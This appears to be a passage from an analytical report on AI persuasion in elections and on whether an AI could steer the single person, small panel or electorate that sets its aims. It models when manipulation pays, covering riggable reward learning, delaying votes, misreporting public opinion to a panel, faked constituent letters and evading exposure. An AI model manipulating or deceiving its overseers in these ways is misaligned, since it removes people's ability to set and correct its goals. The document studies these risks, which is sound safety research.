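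There is no good count of how many voters took a chatbot's advice. In a Pew Research Center survey cited by NPR, about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and 42 percent of those users searched for information with them. That is about a fifth of adults, but that includes searches for any kind of information. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reports that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information, and that chatbots got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates.

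One voter NPR interviewed, Adam Johnson of West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, which declined to tell him how to vote but offered to compare the candidates by criteria he chose. Rafael Batista, who studies the social effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, warned that a chatbot might pick out facts that reinforce what a user already thinks. If so, it would make people on both sides more confident and might change few election results, though a consistent lean towards one side would matter more.

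### Campaigns that send AI texts

In 2026 campaigns also used AI to start conversations by text message. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House in West Virginia, told CBS News he was "personally pretty against AI", but his campaign used chatbots to text voters (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026). Campaigns give these chatbots approved material and instructions on how to talk to people. The chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day and record what voters care about, and some try to change voters' minds.

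NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that companies train these bots to sound like the candidate. Aaron Sheeks, who runs one of them, Akillion, said many of its clients were running for office. People in the political texting industry disagreed about whether AI would transform the work, and some called political texts a limited and annoying tool that AI would not improve.

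Staff time no longer limits the number of conversations a campaign can have. At 5,000 a day, it could talk with 150,000 people in a month, more than half the number who voted in North Carolina's 5th District in 2026. But each of those people has to answer a text from a stranger and keep answering, and AI may do nothing to make them more willing to do so.

### How people react to AI outreach

In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) studied whether people would accept such contact. They asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to name an issue that mattered to them, then to imagine hearing from a campaign that took a different position. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade, and whether it used a human or an AI chatbot. Participants rated their reactions on seven-point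 scales. The table shows the average differences, with the US figure first.

| Reaction | Persuading instead of informing | AI instead of a human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Willingness to take part | -0.18*, -0.23 | 0.02*, -0.03* |
| Feeling that it threatens one's freedom | 0.87, 0.79 | 0.19, 0.27 |
| Acceptability | -0.50, -0.57 | -0.58, -0.55 |
| Expected positive impact | -0.30, -0.31 | -0.44, -0.31 |
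| Intention to avoid future campaign contact | 0.42, 0.56 | 0.38, 0.50 |
| Negative view of the organization | 0.38, 0.40 | 0.55, 0.48 |

\* Not statistically significant.

People disliked attempts to persuade them and disliked the use of AI, but using AI had no detectable effect on whether they said they would take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected the two objections to reinforce each other, but this did not happen in the United States. In the United Kingdom, combining persuasion with AI was less damaging on several measures than the separate effects would suggest.

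A campaign that replaces its canvassers with AI may therefore reach as many voters as before but damage its reputation. In the United Kingdom, people who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to talking with an AI than with a human, so AI might reach some voters whom canvassers cannot. The American result was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

These participants were reacting to a description, and saying you would take part is much easier than answering a text. They were also told that the campaign used AI and, in half the cases, that it wanted to persuade. A campaign that hid both facts might avoid the bad reaction until somebody found out, but disclosure rules increasingly make that illegal.

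### What would have to change for AI to matter more

Suppose a campaign's AI reaches 2 percent of voters, wins over a net 4 in every 100 of them, and half of that change lasts until the vote. The shift is

0.02 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.04 percentage points

In an electorate of a million, the AI talks with 20,000 people, 800 change their minds and 400 of them still vote differently on election day. As a share of the electorate, that is about a third of the shift that would have reversed Georgia's result in 2020. The table shows results under different assumptions, without accounting for any response from opponents.

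| Change to the example | Reach | Acceptance, in points | Persistence | Shift, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2% | 4 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Nothing fades | 2% | 4 | 1 | 0.08 |
| The AI is five times as persuasive | 2% | 20 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| The AI reaches half of all voters | 50% | 4 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| It reaches half and is five times as persuasive | 50% | 20 | 0.5 | 5.00 |

Better persuasion cannot make up for such low reach. An AI that talked to 2 percent of voters in an evenly split electorate and converted every opponent among them would shift the vote by only half a point if half of those conversions lasted. Reach has the most room to grow, but increasing it will be expensive for a campaign that has to buy each conversation.

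A company that runs a popular chatbot already reaches many voters. Velez and colleagues' estimate of 1 point for covert persuasion is an average over everyone in the group, including those who never heard the argument. If half of all voters used such a chatbot and responded similarly, the vote would shift by about half a point, 12 times as much as in the example. With a forecast error of 2 points, that would raise one side's chance of winning an even race from 50 to about 60 percent. The true effect could be zero, and it would probably be smaller in a prominent election. But as Velez and colleagues acknowledge, covert persuasion that looks negligible for each user could still decide a close vote.

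Reach could be higher still in a vote on what an AI should aim at. AI persuasion has low reach in elections because people are free to talk to the AI about something else. If the AI explained the options to each participant and asked for their views, everyone would have a conversation on the right subject, and they might vote before any of the effect had faded. The closest comparison in the UBI experiment is the open conversation, which moved 21 people in every 100, rather than the covert chatbot, which moved about one in every 100.

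## One decider, a small panel or a whole electorate

One person, a small panel or everyone affected could choose an AI's aims. Even if the AI could reach everyone who decides, the three options would differ in how many people's minds it would have to change and in how likely someone would be to notice it trying.

### When steering pays

For an AI that chooses its actions by their expected results, the incentive to steer a decision is

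incentive = Δp × V − C − q × L

Δp is how much the attempt raises the chance of the decision the AI prefers, and V is how much more that decision is worth to the AI than the alternative. C is the cost of the attempt, q is the chance that someone discovers it, and L is what the AI loses if they do.

An AI can have a preference in this sense without having political opinions, if its training rewards success at whatever people decide and some decisions are easier to carry out than others. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and takes the answer as its goal. Becoming a banker brings a reward of 10, and becoming a doctor brings 1. If the child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", it will ask the mother.

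Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process *riggable*, because the learner's actions affect, on average, which goal it learns. Learning is *uninfluenceable* if facts outside the learner's control fix the goal and the learner only discovers them. For example, if the parents already agree, the child learns the same thing whichever parent it asks. If a vote replaces the parents and the rewards stay the same, V is 10 − 1 = 9.

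A riggable learner will accept a loss to get an easier goal. Suppose asking the mother takes one point off the child's reward, whichever career the child then follows. The child still asks her, because it ends up with 9 points instead of 1. In a simulation by Armstrong and colleagues, a learner that knew both parents would say "doctor" asked neither. It stayed officially undecided between the two goals and pursued the banker's reward. An AI could similarly benefit from delaying a vote or choosing whom to consult, without persuading anyone.

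Checking that the AI leaves the average result unchanged is not enough. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and the AI is supposed to score if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it scores if the other side wins. The AI is still equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, but it can now score by losing on purpose. Likewise, in a series of votes, an AI could leave each option winning as often as before, but in the wrong cases.

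As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues suggest giving the AI the goal people would have chosen if nobody had switched it on. The AI would then gain nothing by changing their minds. But somebody would have to estimate the result of a vote that never took place, and people may have no settled opinion on the question until someone explains it to them. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. That warning applies to an AI that takes its aims from regular votes, whether one person votes or a hundred million do.

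Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use a similar baseline. They measure an AI's influence on a person by comparing how the person's preferences develop with how they would have developed if the AI had done nothing. In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob. He hates the first one, so the AI loses 100 points, but seeing it converts him, and the AI gains 100 points for each one after that. The AI's total score becomes positive only at the third step, so an AI that plans only two steps ahead has no reason to start.

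The cost of influence, C, therefore includes whatever the AI could have earned by doing its job instead. The longer a decision stays in force, the more time the AI has to recover C, so a vote that settles an AI's aims for ten years is a more valuable target than one that settles them for a month. But frequent votes give an AI more chances to learn what works. Carroll and colleagues also show that short-term planning can create problems. For example, an AI that considers only the next click may choose clickbait, even though doing so loses the user's trust later.

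Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an AI should aim for when a person's preferences can change, such as satisfying the person's original preferences or their final ones. Each definition either leaves the AI with a reason to influence people in undesirable ways or makes it so cautious that it often does nothing. Their model contains only one person, but adding more people does not remove the problem for any of them. Inferring people's values from their choices does not solve it either. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that this approach counts a manipulated choice as a valid expression of what someone wants.

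### The chance of success

Δp depends on how many people decide. The table shows the chance that an AI gets its preferred decision if everyone starts evenly torn. The panel's nine members vote independently, and the million voters have the shared uncertainty of 2 points used earlier. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, one open conversation about universal basic income produced a shift of 21 points.

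| What the AI does | One decider | Panel of nine | A million voters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Wins over one person completely | 100% | 64% | 50% |
| Wins over three people completely | – | 89% | 50% |
| Moves everyone by 3 points | 53% | 57% | 93% |
| Moves everyone by 21 points | 71% | 91% | almost 100% |

If the AI controls three votes on a panel of nine, it needs two of the other six for a majority. If those six votes are decided by coin tosses, fewer than two go the AI's way in 7 of 64 cases, so the AI wins in the other 57, or 89 percent.

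An AI could influence a nine-member panel by working on two or three members at length, as it might with a single decider, or by giving all nine the same slight push. But the slight push would achieve much less than in a large electorate, because the members' individual differences don't average out.

If the shared uncertainty is 10 points instead of 2, a 3-point shift gives the AI a 62 percent chance with the electorate, down from 93 percent, but a 21-point shift still gives it a 98 percent chance.

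### Many voters are also many witnesses

Steering an electorate takes far more work than steering a small panel. On a panel split six to three, two people have to switch to change the result. In a vote of a million people split 52 to 48, just over 20,000 have to switch. At 21 switches per 100 conversations, that takes about 95,000 conversations, even if none of the effect fades.

In a partisan contest, party cues also make many voters harder to steer. Organized opponents, journalists and auditors can examine and respond to what the AI tells the public, but they don't scrutinize one person's private conversations with it.

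Each conversation is also a possible piece of evidence. If one conversation leads to exposure with probability r, the chance that at least one of k independent conversations does so is

q = 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

If r is 1 in 100,000, a thousand conversations with a single principal carry a 1 percent risk of exposure, while one conversation with each of a million voters makes exposure almost certain.

In the example with V = 9, suppose the AI loses 10 points if it is exposed and nothing by holding the conversations. One 21-point conversation with each decision-maker is then worth 1.9 points with one decider and 3.7 with a panel of nine. With a million voters, the AI gains 4.5 points from the better chance of success but loses 10 from near-certain exposure, for a net −5.5. The panel is the most attractive target because it amplifies the AI's influence with few witnesses.

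This ranking depends on how often a conversation leads to exposure, which nobody has measured. If only one conversation in 10 million did, the risk with a million voters would be about 10 percent, and steering them would be worth about 3.5 points. A subtle lean in how an AI explains the options might be that hard to spot, since each voter has no other explanation to compare it with. Users of Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot were only slightly more likely than others to think it was trying to persuade them. But someone who collected thousands of the AI's answers could find a lean that no single voter would notice.

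### Why each voter may be easier to move

A voter has much less reason than someone deciding alone to check what an AI tells them. Suppose the right decision is worth $10,000 to each person. Someone who decides alone and gets it wrong loses $10,000. In an even race among a million voters, each vote has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of deciding the result, so the expected benefit to a voter of choosing correctly is 20 cents. Most people value even a few minutes of their time at more than that.

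People do not vote only for their own benefit. A voter who valued everybody's $10,000 as much as their own would see an expected benefit of $200,000. But they would still share the blame for a bad result with half a million others, while a single principal would bear it alone, so the voter may be more willing to take the AI's explanation on trust.

An electorate is also more predictable. A message moves only a few people, and with one decider, the AI cannot predict whether that person is one of them. With a million voters, a message that shifts support by 3 points in a test will shift the vote by about 3 points, which may be enough to change the result. A slight bias in a model that advises most voters would add up in the same way.

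### One person with a stake in being right

A single principal may talk with an AI in private for years, and the AI could learn which arguments the person finds convincing, whom they trust and when they are tired. Personalization has added little to persuasion in experiments so far, but the models in those experiments mostly worked from survey answers, not years of conversation. A principal may also rate the AI's answers, and Williams and Carroll's models learned to manipulate simulated users from that kind of feedback. An electorate gives feedback less often, since it may vote only once every few years.

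A principal can also defend against this better than most voters can. They can become an expert, employ advisers who disagree with each other, and take a month over the decision. They also bear the consequences, which gives them a reason to do so.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested whether an AI can mislead people who earn money for correct answers. They recruited 1,242 people online, 888 of whom took a quiz of ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some worked alone. The others chatted during the quiz with either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that the advice might not be helpful and that their partner could be an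 AI.

| Quiz takers' situation | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Alone | 70.2% |
| Claude argued for the right answer | 82.4% |
| A human argued for the right answer | 78.0% |
| Claude argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% |
| A human argued for the wrong answer | 62.4% |

Misleading advice from Claude reduced people's correct answers by about 15 per 100 questions, roughly a fifth of what they would have got right alone. In a follow-up with DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, the reduction was 17.5 per 100. Even models that are now two years old could therefore mislead people who had money at stake. Liu and colleagues paid every quiz taker for accuracy, so the experiment does not show how much worse people would have done without the money.

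The quiz takers also lacked other defences that a principal would have, since they had no advisers and the researchers forbade them to search the web or use other AI tools. They had only a few dollars at stake, much less than someone responsible for a major decision. But a quiz question has a correct answer that people may already know, while a principal who has to choose an AI's aims may have nothing comparable to check its arguments against.

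Quiz takers did learn to distrust a misleading AI. Claude's lead over the human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question. The share of people who followed Claude fell by about 1.6 points per question when it argued for wrong answers, but showed no clear decline when it argued for right ones. Liu and colleagues then looked at people who had stayed at least 80 percent confident of the correct answer while Claude argued against it. These people had followed Claude 72.6 percent of the time before that happened and 60.5 percent afterwards. There was no similar loss of trust in human persuaders. Liu and colleagues suggest that people learned to discount the AI after seeing that it was unreliable, though they had not planned this analysis in advance.

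Long contact could therefore protect a principal from an AI that misleads often. But it might make them more vulnerable to an AI that gives good advice for years and misleads them only once, on the question that matters most. The quiz did not test this, because about half of the advice was misleading from the start. There was no clear decline when Claude was right, which at least suggests that people do not tire of accurate advice.

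Individual quiz takers also varied widely, following Claude's advice on anywhere from 10 to 100 percent of the questions. Some of this spread is chance, since each person answered only ten questions, but it is too wide to be chance alone. A single decider could therefore fall anywhere in this range, while an electorate would follow the advice at close to the average rate.

### When a group protects its members

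We can also use the quiz results to estimate how the same misleading advice would affect a group. Suppose each member is right as often as the quiz takers were, every question is equally hard, and the majority decides. The million voters again have a shared uncertainty of 2 points.

| Value source | Right without advice | Right when Claude misleads everyone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One decider | 70% | 55% |
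| Panel of nine | 90% | 62% |
| A million voters | almost 100% | over 99% |

The advice harms the panel most. Without advice, its members usually correct each other's mistakes, but they can't do so reliably when each is right only 55 percent of the time. The electorate still gets the answer right because 55 percent is a majority. If people had been evenly split before receiving the same advice, only about 35 percent would have chosen correctly afterwards, and the electorate would almost certainly have got the answer wrong.

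An electorate is therefore hard to steer when most people already hold a firm and correct view, and easy when they are evenly divided. With a shared uncertainty of 10 points, a misled electorate would be right about 70 percent of the time instead of over 99 percent. On real questions that most people find confusing, the majority may be wrong before any AI gets involved.

A real panel would discuss the question before voting, so one well-informed member might talk the others out of following bad advice, or one persuaded member might spread it. If every member consults the same model, the nine opinions may amount to little more than one. A single principal's advisers would have the same weakness if they all relied on the model advising the principal.

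### What moves a legislator

Legislators are a better guide than quiz takers to how a panel with real responsibilities behaves. They know the subject better than most voters, they have staff, and their votes are on record. Experiments show that some kinds of contact still influence them considerably.

Bergan (2015) describes an experiment that he and Rick Cole ran in Michigan in 2011, during a campaign for a law against bullying in schools. A consulting firm phoned constituents, described the bill and offered to connect supporters to their legislator. The researchers randomly assigned each legislator either no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65. Those assigned any calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. Additional calls made no detectable difference, and neither did the legislator's party or how competitive the district was.

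In an earlier experiment in New Hampshire, Bergan estimated that emails from constituents raised legislators' support for smoke-free workplace bills by 20 points. The essay *Writing Your Representatives* puts the average at only three emails per legislator. It adds that each legislator there represents about 3,000 people, so three emails may be more than most bills attract.

If all nine members of a panel were evenly torn, a 12-point push on each would raise the chance of winning a majority from 50 to about 77 percent. But each experiment covered only one issue in one state. Bergan cautions that the bullying bill received little publicity and that the parties had no clear positions on it. He expects smaller effects on prominent or polarized issues. A decision about an AI's training data might well be as obscure as the bullying bill.

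Legislators also respond to evidence about what voters want. For *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?* (2011), Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a 2008 special session. They gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wished.

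This is reassuring if the survey is honest. But an AI that collects and summarizes public opinion for a panel could steer the panel by misreporting what people want, without persuading any member of the public. The panel members might believe they were following the voters. If the original answers are public, other people can check for this fairly easily by counting them again.

Lobbyists do much worse. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) ran four experiments in two state legislatures with three lobbyists who supplied research on pending bills. Their estimated effects on public support for the bills ranged from −1.4 to 0 percentage points, and none was distinguishable from zero. Three experiments used emails or letters and counted supportive tweets, which were rare in every group. In the fourth, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues met legislators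 in person, and the researchers counted how many cosponsored the bills.

A nonpartisan member of the legislature's staff gave the same briefings to other legislators. Camp and colleagues estimated that these raised support by 4.0 points, with a standard error of 3.1, so the effect might be zero. That estimate adjusts for two popular bills that were by chance overrepresented in the staffer's group. Without the adjustment, support was 26.7 percent in that group and 16.3 percent among legislators who had no briefing. An experiment with the same staffer a year earlier had found an increase of about 5 points, which makes a real effect more believable. Camp and colleagues think legislators are wary of information from lobbyists and more willing to trust their own staff.

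If they are right, an AI's influence on a panel would depend on the AI's role. Panel members might treat an AI that openly argued for a position as a lobbyist. An AI that prepared their briefing papers would be in the staffer's position, and they would have less reason to be on guard. Relationships may matter too. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Christian Grose and others in which lobbying a legislator's staff worked over dinner but not in the capitol building.

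An AI could also pretend to be many constituents, but such messages carry less weight as they become easier to produce. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* argues that a large number of messages no longer proves that many people care, so legislators have to rely on trust. In its survey of state legislators, the number of messages had no effect on their response to prominent issues and a negative effect on less prominent ones. Sending each legislator a few convincing fake letters could therefore work better than sending thousands, and would leave less evidence.

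### Votes without parties or opponents

A vote on an AI's aims would probably look more like a ballot measure than a general election. Bachmann and colleagues list decisions that a group could make together, including whether to use AI for a given purpose, how to collect its training data, and how to balance accuracy, safety, fairness and cost in its training objective. Few people have settled opinions on most of these, and voters would have no party labels to guide them. The relevant benchmark from field experiments is therefore the result for ballot measures, where ordinary campaign contact moved 3 votes per 100.

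The comparison fits some of these questions better than others. Parties could soon take sides on whether the police should use AI, giving their supporters a cue to follow. They are less likely to take sides on a choice between two training objectives. Bachmann and colleagues consider the details of a model's architecture too specialized for a direct public vote, and suggest that organizations with technical expertise could represent the public. An AI might therefore face an electorate on the broad questions and a small panel on the technical ones. If the panel also wrote the question for the public vote, the AI might need to steer only the panel.

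A vote of this kind might also lack an organized opponent. A candidate has a rival who gains by answering every claim. If an AI quietly favoured the training objective that was easier for it to satisfy, perhaps nobody would gain enough from the alternative to campaign for it. Any opponents would also have to understand the question well enough to see what the AI had left out, and they might need another AI's help.

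Nearly all the experiments on AI persuasion, including the quiz, expose people to only one persuader. Their results are a fairly good guide to a vote in which nobody campaigns against that persuader, but a poor guide to a contested vote.

In a contested vote, the two sides are seldom equally persuasive. Suppose one AI moves people by 10 points and its rival moves them back by 8. In an evenly split vote with a shared uncertainty of 2 points, the net gain of 2 points raises the better persuader's chance of winning to about 84 percent. A single evenly torn decider would choose the better persuader's side only 52 percent of the time. Competition might therefore protect a single decider better than it protects an electorate. This assumes that the two effects add up. If hearing both sides leads people to examine the arguments more carefully, the better persuader may lose its advantage, or the side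 with the better evidence may gain one.

Competition helps much less if both sides use the same model. Each campaign could ask it for the strongest case and get a convincing one, but one side's case could be slightly better, and neither campaign would have an obvious reason to complain. Researchers could look for a lean by measuring how far the model moves people toward each side, but a difference might only mean that one side has better arguments. A second model with different training would be a more useful check, provided it did not share the first one's lean.

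The table lists conditions that would make one value source easier to steer than the others. The comparisons are all inferences, because no experiment has compared attempts to steer one person, a panel and an electorate on the same decision.

| Condition | Easiest target | Measured | Inferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI can talk at length with only one person | Single principal | AI can mislead people paid for accuracy | That it also works on a principal with advisers and high stakes |
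| The AI gives sound advice for years, then misleads once | Single principal | No clear fall in compliance with correct advice over ten questions | That trust built over years carries over to the misleading advice |
| Voters have party cues and hear from both sides | Single principal or panel | Late campaign contact has almost no average effect in general elections | That AI persuasion would be similarly weak |
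| Most people already hold a correct view | Panel, then single principal | Accuracy of individual quiz takers with and without misleading advice | How groups of such people would decide |
| The issue is obscure and the AI prepares the briefings | Panel | Constituents' messages and survey results change legislators' votes; the evidence on staff briefings is weaker | That an AI would be trusted like a member of staff |
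| Each conversation carries a real risk of exposure | Panel or single principal | Users only slightly notice a restrained covert chatbot | How often a conversation would lead to exposure |
| The AI explains an evenly balanced question to everyone, and nobody opposes it | Electorate | Single AI conversations shift stated votes on policies by about 20 points | That the shift lasts until the vote and changes the result |
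| Two AIs compete, and one is slightly more persuasive | Electorate | Effects of hearing one side only | That the effects of two sides subtract |
| Everyone consults the same model | Electorate, if opinion is evenly divided | Models differ in how far they move people | That a lean is shared, goes unnoticed and moves votes together |
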